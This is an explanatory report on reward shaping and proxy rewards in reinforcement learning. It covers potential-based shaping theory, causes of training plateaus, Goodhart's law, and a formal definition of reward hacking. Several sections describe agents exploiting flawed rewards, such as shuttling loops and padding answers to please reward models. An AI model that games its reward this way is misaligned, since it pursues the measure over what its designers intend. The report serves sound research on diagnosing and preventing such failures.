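# When proxy and shaping rewards overtake the true objective in reinforcement learning

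## Rewards, proxies and what it means for an agent to stall

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to increase the total numerical reward it receives. A designer chooses how to compute the reward, in the hope that an agent with a high total will also be doing the intended task. Often the designer cannot compute a reward that measures the task itself, or can do so only rarely, and so trains the agent on something easier to measure. The agent may then keep earning this substitute reward while its performance on the task stops improving or gets worse. This happens in simulated games, robotics and language model training, and it has several causes that look similar to an observer.

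### A robot and a door

A robot is in a straight corridor, ten steps from a door it has to reach. Its *state* is its position, and its *actions* are a step forward and a step back. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Two examples are "always step forward" and "alternate forward and back". Training is a search for a policy that gets more reward.

One attempt from start to finish is an episode, and the reward summed over an episode is the *return*. Most methods shrink later rewards by a *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write the quantity that training tries to maximise as

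$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here π is the policy, R is the reward for taking action a in state s at step t, and E is an average over chance. Suppose the robot earns 1 for reaching the door and nothing otherwise, with γ = 0.99. The first step is t = 0, so if the robot walks straight to the door and arrives on the tenth step, the reward counts for 0.99⁹, or about 0.91. If it delays and arrives on the hundredth step, the reward counts for about 0.37.

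A reward of this kind is *sparse*. A robot that starts out moving at random may wander for a long time before it receives any reward, and until then it has no information about which steps were good. A *dense* reward gives feedback at most steps, for instance by penalizing the robot for its distance from the door. Yu and colleagues describe this distance reward as a common fix for the sparse one.

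The 1 for reaching the door is the *true reward* (also called the task, external or extrinsic reward), which measures what the designer wants. A *proxy reward* is any reward that the designer uses in training instead of the true reward or in addition to it. A *shaping reward* is a proxy added to the true reward to guide the agent.

### Why designers use proxies, and where the proxies come from

Designers usually shape rewards to speed up learning. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) lists sparse, delayed and weakly informative rewards as the obstacles that shaping addresses, and distinguishes adding to a reward from replacing it. The distinction matters when diagnosing a stall, because a designer who adds a bonus can still evaluate the agent against the true reward, which may no longer be available if it was replaced.

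Even with an added bonus, the check can disappear in practice. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and judged that 13 used shaping, such as rewards for staying near the centre of the lane or for not changing lanes. They examined eight of those 13 closely, and none stated which parts of its reward were shaping and which measured good driving.

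Proxies come from three sources. A person can write one by hand. In a standard simulated walking task, for example, designers reward the agent for staying upright and moving forward, and penalise it for the effort its joints exert. The agent can also compute its own *intrinsic reward*, for instance one that is higher in states it has seldom visited or where its predictions are wrong. According to Yu and colleagues, designers commonly combine this with the true reward in a weighted sum. Finally, a program can learn the reward from data, such as demonstrations or people's choices between two pieces of behaviour. A network trained to predict such choices is a *reward model*.

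Calling any reward "true" is a simplification. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, argue that a written reward is only an observation about what its designer wants, made with particular training situations in mind. Experimenters pick one reward and treat it as true, but outside the laboratory somebody has to judge what the true objective is. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes that every extra shaping component also gives the policy another possible thing to exploit.

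### What "preferring the proxy" means

Suppose the designer gives the robot a reward of 0.1 for every step that brings it closer to the door, but forgets to penalize steps away from it. Walking directly to the door now earns about 0.96 in bonuses and 0.91 for reaching the door, for a total of 1.87. Moving back and forth forever earns 0.1 on every other step, which comes to about 5.03 after discounting. This back-and-forth movement is a *positive cycle*, a loop that earns net reward each time round without advancing the task.

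Here, an agent "prefers" the proxy when the training reward ranks a proxy-collecting policy above a task-completing one and learning finds the proxy-collecting policy. This definition does not concern desires. The shuttling robot correctly optimised the reward its designer gave it, but that reward was the wrong one. Knox and colleagues therefore object to the common terms "reward hacking" and "specification gaming", which they think unfairly blame the agent for correctly optimising a flawed function.

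Both halves of the definition are needed. If the bonus is cut to 0.01 per step, walking directly to the door earns about 1.01, more than the 0.50 from shuttling endlessly. A robot might still end up shuttling because it found the small, frequent bonuses before it found the door, and an observer watching it could not tell which bonus the designer had set.

### Four causes of a plateau

A *plateau* is a stretch of training in which the true reward stops rising, regardless of how the proxy reward changes. Plateaus have at least four different causes.

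**Cause 1: the best policy under the training reward is not the task policy.** The robot with the 0.1 bonus is an example, and more training will only make it shuttle more efficiently. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, used almost the same flawed reward as a control condition. Their agent had to cross a small grid through a single opening in a line of wall or lava, and it earned a bonus whenever its straight-line distance to the goal fell, with no deduction when the distance rose. None of 20 runs learned the task. Episodes that ran out of time collected 11.0 to 11.5 in bonuses, whereas a direct walk collects about 1 and the task reward cannot exceed 1. The gap is much smaller with discounting. They put the discounted value of endless shuttling at about 2.0, the same order of magnitude as the value of reaching the goal. The reward is therefore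 the likely cause of the failures, but the margin is smaller than 0 out of 20 suggests, and poor learning may have contributed.

The effect can also be mild. Knox and colleagues cite a racing agent that completed its laps but stalled before it learned a good line, because it was rewarded for keeping to the centre of the track.

**The second cause is that learning stalls before the agent reaches the best policy, even though that policy is the right one.** This can happen without a proxy. Khabibullaev and Dandekar also trained agents on the true reward alone, which rewarded only reaching the goal. In the five runs they analysed on the lava grid, 22% of the final episodes still timed out, while under 2% ended in the lava. In 88% of the timeouts, the agent never crossed the line because it could not find the opening. Anyone who blames a plateau on a shaping reward should first check how the agent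 performs without one.

**The third cause is that the proxy has no more information about the true reward.** Suppose the designer replaces the true reward with the reading of a distance sensor that shows zero anywhere within two steps of the door. The proxy is a good guide until the robot is within two steps. The robot can then stall without having found a loop or an exploit, because stopping short and going through the door score the same.

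**Cause 4: the true reward peaks, then falls.** Suppose a reward model rates how close the door appears in the robot's camera images. At first, walking to the door raises both the rating and the true reward. Later the robot finds a poster of a door at the other end of the corridor, which the model rates even higher, and the policy gradually shifts towards walking to the poster. *Over-optimisation* is the stage of training at which the proxy still rises while the true reward falls. As with the shuttling robot, the reward ends up favouring the wrong policy, but this run passed through a good policy on the way, and someone could have stopped training at that point.

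Knox and colleagues explain the decline in terms of correlation. A proxy may correlate closely with performance over ordinary behaviour, but strong optimisation then leads the agent to unusual behaviour in which a small gain in the proxy comes with a large loss in everything else. They connect this with Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The term covers several distinct mechanisms.

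To say how much optimisation is too much, researchers need a measure of how far training has moved the policy. The usual one is the *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler). For each possible action, take the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one, and average these logarithms using the new probabilities as weights. Say the robot meets a fork and at the start of training goes left or right with probability 0.5 each. After training it goes left with probability 0.9. The divergence is

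$$0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.529 - 0.161 = 0.368$$

An unchanged policy gives a KL divergence of 0. A policy that goes left 99 times in 100 gives about 0.64, and one that always goes left gives ln 2, about 0.69, which is the maximum for this fork. Divergences add up over successive forks, so long outputs can reach large values through modest changes at each step. For a policy that goes left 9 times in 10, the total over ten such forks is 3.68. At a single fork, the same change gives 0.51 if the divergence is measured from the new policy to the old, with the old probabilities as weights. KL divergence measures only how far a policy has moved, so a large value doesn't necessarily mean the policy has become worse.

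### Telling a faulty reward from faulty learning

When a trained agent fails at its task, the failure alone is not enough to identify the cause. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) notes that when the reward is learned from data, the fault may lie in the reward or in the training on it, and it is often unclear which. The two problems need quite different fixes, so a wrong guess can waste months of work on an algorithm that already worked.

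A simple way to find out whether the reward or the learning is at fault is to take a policy that does solve the task, from a human or a hand-written script, and score it on the training reward. If it scores below the agent, the reward is at fault; if it scores above, the learning is. Ng describes this test in *Advice for applying Machine Learning*, a set of Stanford lecture slides, using a simulated helicopter that flies worse than a human pilot. He first rules out the simulator as the cause, which he would suspect if the controller flew well in simulation but badly outdoors. Ng (2018), in *Machine Learning Yearning*, adds that the comparison policy need not be optimal, only better at the task than the agent, and that a tie also means the reward is at fault, because it doesn't distinguish the better policy from the worse one. The robot with the blunt distance sensor would produce a tie.

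A reward can sometimes be tested without training an agent. Knox and colleagues used nine published driving rewards to compare a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. The crash scored higher under seven of them.

*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) describes agents that appeared to prefer a proxy but had failed to learn a solution that the reward favoured. The agent had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Besides the task reward, it earned at every step the amount by which its "drive" fell. The drive was the sum of the squares of three artificial needs, which each started at 0.5 and grew with time, so its starting value was 0.75. Metoyer then added an action that reset all three needs to zero. With that action available, agents solved the task in 2 of 80 training runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it. The final agents typically earned a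 discounted return of about 0.7 per episode, while the best solving runs that Metoyer constructed on the same layouts earned at least 1.46.

If a policy that solves the task outscores the agent, that shows only that the agent's policy is not optimal. Another policy that never solves the task might score higher still. Metoyer rules this out with an upper bound on what such a policy can earn. The falls in drive sum to the starting drive minus the final one, so no policy can earn more than 0.75 from its needs, and a policy that never solves the task earns nothing else. On all 200 layouts checked, some solving run earned more than 0.75. Metoyer made this calculation after the experiments and for an agent that sees the whole layout, while the trained agents saw only a small window. But agents with the same window nearly always succeeded without the reset action, so the window is unlikely to explain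 the stalling.

A solver's failure to beat the cap can also be misleading, because another solver may beat it under the same reward. With the needs growing at the fastest rate tried and no reset action in use, the shortest solution scored at or below the 0.75 cap on 35 of the 200 layouts, but a solution that dropped and picked up the key one extra time beat the cap on all of them. It is therefore worth trying several solvers before rewriting the reward.

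The score also has to be the one the learner optimises, including its discount. In another of Khabibullaev and Dandekar's conditions, the shaping was potential-based, meaning that the shaping reward was the discounted change in a value assigned to each state. Three of ten runs with a narrow field of view got stuck in loops. Without discounting, timed-out episodes in those runs scored 2.51 to 2.77 and successful ones 2.11 to 2.14, so the reward appears to favour timing out. With the discount used in training, the shaping rewards add up to nearly the same total in every episode, and successful episodes score higher. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested one explanation for the loops, found that it did not account for them, and left the cause open.

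The test and the training curves together help narrow down which of the four causes applies. If a run peaked and then fell, a copy of the policy saved at the peak can serve as the solver.

| Cause of the plateau | Training reward over time | True reward over time | A solving policy, scored on the training reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reward favours another policy | Rises | Stays low or levels off | Below the agent |
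| 2. Learning is stuck | Levels off | Levels off | Above the agent |
| 3. Proxy has run out of information | Levels off | Levels off | Level with the agent |
| 4. Over-optimisation | Keeps rising | Rises, then falls | Below the late agent |

These are typical patterns, and seeing them requires a separate record of the true reward. *LongTraceRL* (2026), a study of language models that answer questions about long texts, shows that a single combined curve can be misleading. One version of the training gave credit for mentioning the right evidence even when the final answer was wrong, while another gave this credit only when the answer was correct. The first version's combined reward ended higher than the second's, but its rewards for evidence and for correct answers were both lower.

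## Theory: when a shaping reward changes the best behaviour

*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) gives an early and much-cited example of a harmful shaping reward. The agent was trained to keep a bicycle balanced and drive it to a goal. In the first experiments, as quoted in Klassen's slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), the agent received a reward for driving towards the goal but no punishment for driving away. It drove in circles of 20 to 50 metres radius around its starting point, earning reward for the half or so of each lap that approached the goal and moving away without penalty for the rest.

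The circle is a positive cycle, like the robot's path up and down its corridor, and it too changes the best policy only if it earns more reward than reaching the goal. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) traced some well-known failures of reward shaping to bonuses that lack a particular mathematical form. Klassen's slides of the same title explain the paper.

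### When a loop pays more than the goal

Klassen gives an example with four states in a row and a goal at the right-hand end. Each step gives a reward of −1, except the step into the goal, which gives 100. To teach the agent to move right, the designer adds 3 for every step to the right that doesn't reach the goal. A step right then gives 2 and a step left gives −1, so stepping left and then right gives a net reward of 1. Klassen does not discount later rewards, so an agent that repeats this loop forever collects unlimited reward, which is more than it can get by reaching the goal.

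With a discount factor γ below 1, the loop has a finite value. The discounted figures that follow are new arithmetic on Klassen's chain and do not come from his slides. Put the agent next to the goal. If it finishes, it gets 100 at once. If it steps back and forth for ever, it gets

$$-1 + 2\gamma - \gamma^2 + 2\gamma^3 - \dots = \frac{2\gamma - 1}{1 - \gamma^2}$$

The return from looping forever is about 49 at γ = 0.99, so finishing is better, but it rises to about 499 at γ = 0.999, which makes looping better. The best choice changes near γ = 0.995. Looping for a while and then finishing is never best, because its return always falls between those of finishing immediately and looping forever.

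The discount factor γ sets how far ahead the agent effectively looks, roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps. The loop earns half a point per step on average, so its value is about half that horizon, and it overtakes the goal reward of 100 at a horizon of about 200 steps. Doubling the goal reward to 200 only moves the switch to a horizon of about 400 steps, or γ ≈ 0.9975.

The size of the bonus matters too. For a bonus b, the loop is worth (γ(b − 1) − 1)/(1 − γ²), which gives a threshold for each discount factor:

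| Discount factor | Rough horizon in steps | Value of looping with a bonus of 3 | Bonus above which looping beats finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 4.2 | 23.2 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 49.2 | 4.0 |
| 0.995 | 200 | 99.2 | 3.0 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 499.2 | 2.2 |

As the horizon grows, the threshold falls towards 2, the bonus that exactly offsets the penalty for the two steps in a loop. A designer who raises the discount factor to make an agent more far-sighted can therefore turn a harmless bonus into a harmful one without changing the reward.

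A time limit has a similar effect. Without discounting, looping for the whole episode earns more than finishing straight away if the episode lasts more than 200 steps. An agent that can observe how much time is left earns even more by looping until the last moment and then finishing, which collects both rewards. An evaluation that recorded only whether the agent reached the goal would not detect the delay.

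### Charging for steps backwards

Randløv and Alstrøm's agent could profit from circling because it never had to pay back the reward for approaching the goal. The solution in Ng and colleagues is to give each state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, and to make the shaping reward for moving from s to s′ the discounted change in potential:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compares the potential to the height of a landscape. The agent gains reward for going uphill and loses it for coming down. Klassen gives the four states of the chain the potentials 0, 3, 6 and 9. Without discounting, a forward step still earns an extra 3, but a backward step now loses an extra 3, so one trip round the loop has a net reward of −2, the same as without shaping.

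The theorem is that, for any choice of potentials, a policy is optimal with the shaping reward if and only if it is optimal without it. The quickest proof adds up the shaping rewards along an episode. The first three are

$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big) + \gamma\big(\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big) + \gamma^2\big(\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)\big)$$

The terms in Φ(s₁) cancel, and so do those in Φ(s₂), leaving γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. After T steps the total is

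$$\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the potentials are bounded and γ is below 1, the first term goes to zero as T grows. The remaining term, −Φ(s₀), depends only on the starting state, so shaping adds the same amount to every policy's return and can't change which policy is best.

The goal's potential on the chain is 0 here. Klassen uses 9 instead, which leaves the best policy on this chain unchanged.

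| Training reward | Finish, γ = 0.99 | Loop for ever, γ = 0.99 | Finish, γ = 0.999 | Loop for ever, γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward only | 100 | −100 | 100 | −1,000 |
| With 3 added for forward steps | 100 | 49 | 100 | 499 |
| With potential-based shaping | 91 | −109 | 91 | −1,009 |

Potential-based shaping lowers every value by 9, the potential of the state next to the goal, so the gap between finishing and looping stays the same.

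Klassen presents a second proof, which compares single actions. Let Q*(s, a) be the expected discounted return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. It satisfies the *Bellman equation*, which splits this return into the next reward and the value of the state the agent reaches:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[R + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\big]$$

Subtract Φ(s) from both sides. Then, inside the brackets, add γΦ(s′) and subtract it again:

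$$Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[R + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma \max_{a'}\big(Q^*(s',a') - \Phi(s')\big)\big]$$

The terms before the maximum are the true reward plus the shaping reward, so Q* − Φ satisfies the Bellman equation of the shaped task. When rewards are bounded and γ is below 1, that equation has only one solution, so Q* − Φ gives the shaped task's optimal action values. Shaping therefore subtracts the same amount, Φ(s), from the value of every action in state s, and the ranking of the actions stays the same.

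Klassen points out that the same identity holds for any fixed policy. If a policy's shaped return from some state is 5 below the best possible, its true return from that state is also 5 below the best possible. This matters because training rarely finds an exactly optimal policy.

### Two ways to misread the formula

Individual shaping rewards can still look wrong. A natural potential is minus the distance to the goal, so a robot ten steps from its door has Φ = −10. With γ = 0.99, standing still earns it 0.99 × (−10) + 10 = 0.1 on every step, which looks like a reward for doing nothing. Over an endless episode, those rewards add up to 10 after discounting, the same total the robot gets by walking to the door, where the potential is 0.

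Bahrpeyma points out that, in general, a cycle can contain steps with positive shaping rewards, and that the theorem only prevents a policy from raising its total by looping. Without discounting, the same rewards would seem to favour standing still, as Khabibullaev and Dandekar's undiscounted scores seemed to favour timing out.

The other mistake is to leave out γ and use Φ(s′) − Φ(s) with an agent that discounts. This adds (1 − γ)Φ(s′) to the shaping reward at each step. At γ = 0.99, an agent that stays in states with a potential of about 500 gains about 5 per step, which outweighs a step penalty of 1.

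### Is a potential the only safe form?

The 1999 theorem also has a converse. Ng and colleagues showed that for every bonus without the potential-based form, there is some task in which it changes the best policy, so such a bonus may lead to suboptimal policies unless one makes further assumptions about the task. It does not change the best policy in every task. The bonus of 3 on the chain, for example, is not potential-based but leaves the best policy unchanged at γ = 0.99.

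The converse is easiest to see without discounting. If the bonuses around every loop add up to zero, then every route between two states collects the same total, and those totals define a potential. If the bonuses around some loop add up to more than zero, there is a true reward that makes the loop slightly worse than leaving it, and the bonus reverses that choice. If they add up to less than zero, the bonus can likewise make the agent leave a loop that the true reward slightly favours.

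Grześ (2017) proves both halves of the theorem in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* by counting how often a policy visits each state. A potential cancels everywhere except at the start, because every arrival in a state is followed by a departure. Other shaping rewards cancel only if the designer fits them to the task's probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action. An agent usually has to learn because nobody knows those probabilities. When the designer knows more about the task, more bonuses are safe. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises all the reward changes that preserve a given task's optimal policies. Researchers have also found ways to convert curiosity bonuses into safe forms.

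### Where the episode ends

The telescoping proof assumes an endless episode, so the last term, γᵀΦ(s_T), shrinks to zero. Many episodes end after a few dozen steps, when the term is still large, and different policies may end in different states.

Grześ gives an example in which potential-based shaping reverses the best choice between two exits. From a state with potential 0, one action leads to an exit with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. The other leads to an exit with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With shaping, the first action is worth 1,000γ and the second 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the exit with no reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

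To solve this, set the *potential* of the final state to zero, so that the last step cancels all the shaping reward the agent has gained by climbing. On the chain, the reward for the final step is then 100 − 9 = 91, where the 9 subtracted equals the total of the bonuses for earlier steps. Setting the shaping reward on the last step to zero is not enough. Suppose each exit has a waiting room in front of it, and the two rooms have potentials of 1,000 and 10. The agent collects the increase in potential when it enters a room and never gives it back.

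The potential needs to be zero wherever an episode stops, including at a time limit. If an episode runs out of time in a state that other episodes pass through, the state's potential needs to be zero only for the episode that ends there, and it can keep its usual value in the others.

This condition is easy to break without noticing. Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, use a language model's estimate of an agent's progress as the potential. They check the theorem on a three-state task where the best policy has a value of 0.90 from the start. With a potential of 0 at the final state and 1 everywhere else, shaping should lower this value to −0.10. They report 0.71, which is the value if the final state also has potential 1, because the leftover term is then 0.9² = 0.81 and 0.90 + 0.81 − 1 = 0.71. The best policy stayed the same under all four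 potentials they tried, but their task has only one final state, so it could not have revealed the problem with two exits.

### Potentials that change during training

A designer may want to revise the potentials as the agent learns. Some researchers believed that the potentials had to settle down before the agent could. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved otherwise. The potentials can keep changing, provided that the shaping reward uses each state's potential at the time of the visit:

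$$F = \gamma\Phi(s', t') - \Phi(s, t)$$

Here t is the time the agent arrived in s, and t′ is the time it arrived in s′. The potential the agent receives on arriving in a state is then the same one it gives up on leaving, so the sum telescopes as before. Devlin and Kudenko also demonstrated the result by running agents with random potentials that never converged, in a single-agent and a multi-agent task.

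If the two values differ, the difference stays in the agent's return. This happens in Hounwanou and colleagues' method when the subgoal changes. Their language model scores a state from 0 to 1 for progress on the current subgoal, and their formula scores both ends of a step against the same subgoal. Suppose the agent has just fetched a key and must now open a door, and its current state scores 1 for the first subgoal and 0.2 for the second. If the potential equals the score, the agent gains 1 on entering the state and loses only 0.2 on leaving it, so 0.8 stays in its return. Their proof relies on the sum telescoping throughout, but it does so only while the subgoal stays the same. Scoring the state against the new subgoal on arrival would restore the cancellation.

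Many modern methods store past steps and train on them again later, which can create another mismatch. According to Bahrpeyma, the guarantee fails if a program updates the potential of the arrival state in a stored step but not that of the departure state. Updating both to the current potential is valid at that moment, but the learner then trains on a series of slightly different rewards, and the theorem does not cover how well it will learn from them.

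The guarantee is weaker with several agents. Potential-based shaping preserves the *Nash equilibria*, the combinations of policies in which no agent can do better by changing its own policy alone. Devlin and Kudenko note that it can still affect which equilibrium the agents reach. The condition on final states matters here too. Grześ describes a two-agent game with outcomes worth 10, 9 and −10, in which a large enough potential on the −10 outcome creates a new equilibrium that leads both agents to that outcome.

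### The right optimum, learned slowly

The theorem concerns which policy is best and doesn't guarantee that an agent will find it sooner. Hounwanou and colleagues separate these two questions and claim to answer only the first. They write that a poor potential "can only slow learning". Wiewiora's result helps explain why the slowdown can be severe.

His result concerns *Q-learning*, a method that keeps a table with an estimated return for every action in every state. After each step it moves the relevant estimate part of the way towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. Compare two such learners. The first receives potential-based shaping and starts with every estimate at 0. The second receives no shaping, but its estimates for each state s start at Φ(s). After a first step with true reward r, the gap between target and estimate is

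$$\underbrace{r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + 0 - 0}_{\text{with shaping}} \quad\text{and}\quad \underbrace{r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)}_{\text{with initial values}}$$

The two are equal, so both learners change their estimates by the same amount, and Wiewiora shows by induction that this remains true as long as they have the same experiences. Their estimates for every action in a state s therefore differ by Φ(s). Most learners choose actions by comparing estimates within a state, and two learners that do so will behave identically. A fixed potential is in effect a first guess at how good each state is. The equivalence fails if the potential changes during training, because the initial values can't reflect later changes. Bahrpeyma also warns against assuming the equivalence for neural networks.

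The best potential would be the true optimal value of each state, which would make the optimal value of every state in the shaped task zero. Ng and colleagues built potentials that approximate it. One of their tasks is a grid where each step gives a reward of −1 and each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise. The agent therefore advances roughly 0.8 squares per step, so they set the potential to minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, which is −12.5 at ten squares away. In another task, the agent had to collect numbered flags in order, and they estimated each state's value from the number of flags already collected.

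Wiewiora warns that in tasks where the agent has to reach a goal, starting values that are too low can make the time to first reach it grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. In deterministic environments, values that are too high keep that time polynomial. An agent with a badly chosen potential may therefore make no progress for longer than anyone is willing to train it, even though the shaping leaves the best policy unchanged.

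Changes to the potential that leave the best behaviour the same in theory can still affect learning. Adding a constant c to the potential of every non-final state changes the shaping reward on ordinary steps by −(1 − γ)c and shifts all returns from a given start equally. Bahrpeyma reports that Müller and Kudenko (2025) found that such shifts measurably improved potential-based shaping in deep reinforcement learning. Bahrpeyma's review found proofs that shaping speeds up learning only for particular constructions. A run that gets stuck under correct potential-based shaping, as some of Khabibullaev and Dandekar's did in small grid worlds, points to a problem with the learning or the true reward.

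All of these guarantees assume that the agent is trained on the sum of the true reward and the shaping reward. A potential-based reward that meets the conditions gives every policy the same total from a given start, so an agent trained on it alone would have no reason to prefer one policy to another. If a proxy replaces the true reward, policies are ranked by the proxy alone, and the theorem does not guarantee that this ranking is correct.

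## Theory: when optimising a proxy lowers the true reward

When a proxy replaces the true reward, training moves towards the policies the proxy ranks highest, including any it ranks highly by mistake. This is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind it, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) summarises.

### Four kinds of Goodhart's law

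*Regressional Goodhart* occurs when the proxy is the true reward plus some error. Suppose a reward model's score for an answer is the answer's quality plus an independent error, where quality and error are both normally distributed with mean zero and equal variance. The highest-scoring answers tend to have both high quality and a positive error, so an answer that scores 4 has an expected quality of only 2. Expected quality still rises with the score, at half the rate. In this form, regressional Goodhart slows progress but doesn't cause a plateau.

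*Embedded Agency* calls regressional Goodhart, in which selecting for a high proxy score also selects for noise, the easiest kind of Goodhart's law to beat, because Bayes' rule gives the right correction. But if the correction halves every score, the ranking stays the same and the agent still picks the same answer. The correction improves the choice only if some scores are noisier than others.

Optimising a proxy does more harm when extreme errors are common. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same model, M = G + ξ, and finds only a very weak effect for normal errors. If the errors instead follow a power law with a heavier tail than quality has, score and quality are negatively correlated among the top scores. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes how optimisation goes from useful to useless to harmful as the error's tail gets heavier relative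 to the goal's. At the useless stage, the proxy no longer provides information about the goal (cause 3), although here the training reward can keep rising because the error grows. The harmful stage is over-optimisation (cause 4).

Suppose the quality of answers follows a standard normal distribution and each score equals the answer's quality, except that one answer in 10,000 triggers a bug that adds a random amount between 100 and 10,000 to its score. The top-scoring answer out of 100 has an expected quality of about 2.5, and the top one out of 1,000 about 2.9. The expected quality falls to about 1.4 for the top answer out of 10,000, and to close to 0 out of 100,000, which is no better than an answer picked at random.

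*Extremal Goodhart* occurs when optimisation pushes the agent out of the range where the proxy and the true reward are correlated. In an example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), a language model answers a prompt in one of three ways, with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. The answers' true acceptabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but a flawed reward model scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. Under the original probabilities, score and acceptability have a correlation of about 0.88, because the language model rarely gives the third answer. A policy that only maximises the score always gives the third answer, which is the least acceptable.

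The intermediate stages in the table below were calculated for this report from that example. In each row, each answer's original probability is multiplied by e^(k × score), and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. This gives the policy that maximises the expected score minus 1/k times the KL divergence from the original policy. A larger k weakens the KL penalty and so means stronger optimisation.

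| Strength of optimisation, k | Share of the third answer | Average score | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 30 | 7% | 0.619 | 0.862 |
| 100 | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 200 | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| No limit | 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 |

The policy moves from the second answer to the first, a real improvement, and then to the third. After k = 30 the score rises by only another 0.02, while acceptability falls by more than half. This is over-optimisation (cause 4), whereas a learner that went straight to the third answer would show cause 1, a reward that favours another policy from the start.

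*Causal Goodhart* occurs when the proxy and the true reward are correlated but raising the proxy does not raise the true reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses answer length as an example. Informative answers may be both longer and better, so a reward model may learn to reward length. A policy that optimises this score will produce longer answers that are no more informative. The training reward then rises while the true reward levels off (cause 1), or falls if readers dislike padding (cause 4).

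*Adversarial Goodhart* involves somebody gaming the proxy (*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI*, 2020). In reinforcement learning, that can be the agent. The robot that walked to a poster of a door was an extremal case, since the poster was already there. If it took the poster down and held it in front of its camera, the case would be adversarial. Such gaming can produce cause 1 or cause 4, depending on whether the robot first learned to use the door. According to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the models in its experiments were probably too weak for adversarial effects, and its measured trends might break down with stronger ones.

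None of the four kinds explains cause 2, where learning gets stuck even though the reward ranks the policies correctly.

### Almost every proxy can mislead

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a proxy can rule out such failures altogether. They call two rewards *hackable* if some pair of policies π and π′ exists that the rewards rank in opposite orders:

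$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

Here J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. A tie does not count as a reversal, so a proxy can give equal expected returns to policies that the true reward ranks differently and still be unhackable.

Their first example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom, the proxy and the true reward are an unhackable pair, because ignoring the kitchen changes the difference in value between two outcomes by at most 1, which is never enough to reverse their ranking. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the pair is hackable, because the robot prefers cleaning the attic to cleaning the other two rooms, which together are worth more to the owner.

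The robot in this example picks a fixed set of rooms, but letting it choose at random changes the result. Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with three policies, A, B and C. The following table gives example values for each.

| Policy | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 |
| B | 6 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 |
| A with probability 0.3, otherwise C | 3 | 0.3 |

The proxy never reverses the ranking of A, B and C, but it ranks the random mixture above B, even though B has twice the mixture's true reward.

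The same argument works for any two rewards, as long as the agent can mix policies and neither reward gives every policy the same value. If the rewards are unhackable, they share a best policy and a worst policy. For any other policy, one mixture of the best and worst has the same true value, and one has the same proxy value. For B, these mixtures choose A with probabilities 0.6 and 0. If the two mixtures choose the best policy with different probabilities, a mixture halfway between them beats the original policy on one reward and loses to it on the other. This can't happen if the rewards are unhackable, so the probabilities must be equal for every policy, and both rewards must rank all policies identically.

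Skalse and colleagues prove the same theorem for ordinary policies, which choose action probabilities separately in each state and cannot toss a coin at the start of an episode and remember the result. Two rewards are unhackable over all such policies only if one of them gives every policy the same value or both rank all policies identically. Adding valid potential-based shaping to the true reward, for example, leaves the ranking unchanged. The theorem still holds when only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy, or only nearly deterministic ones, are considered.

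The theorem assumes that a policy's return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, and that policies can vary continuously. If the policies are instead limited to a finite list with at least two different patterns of behaviour, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it.

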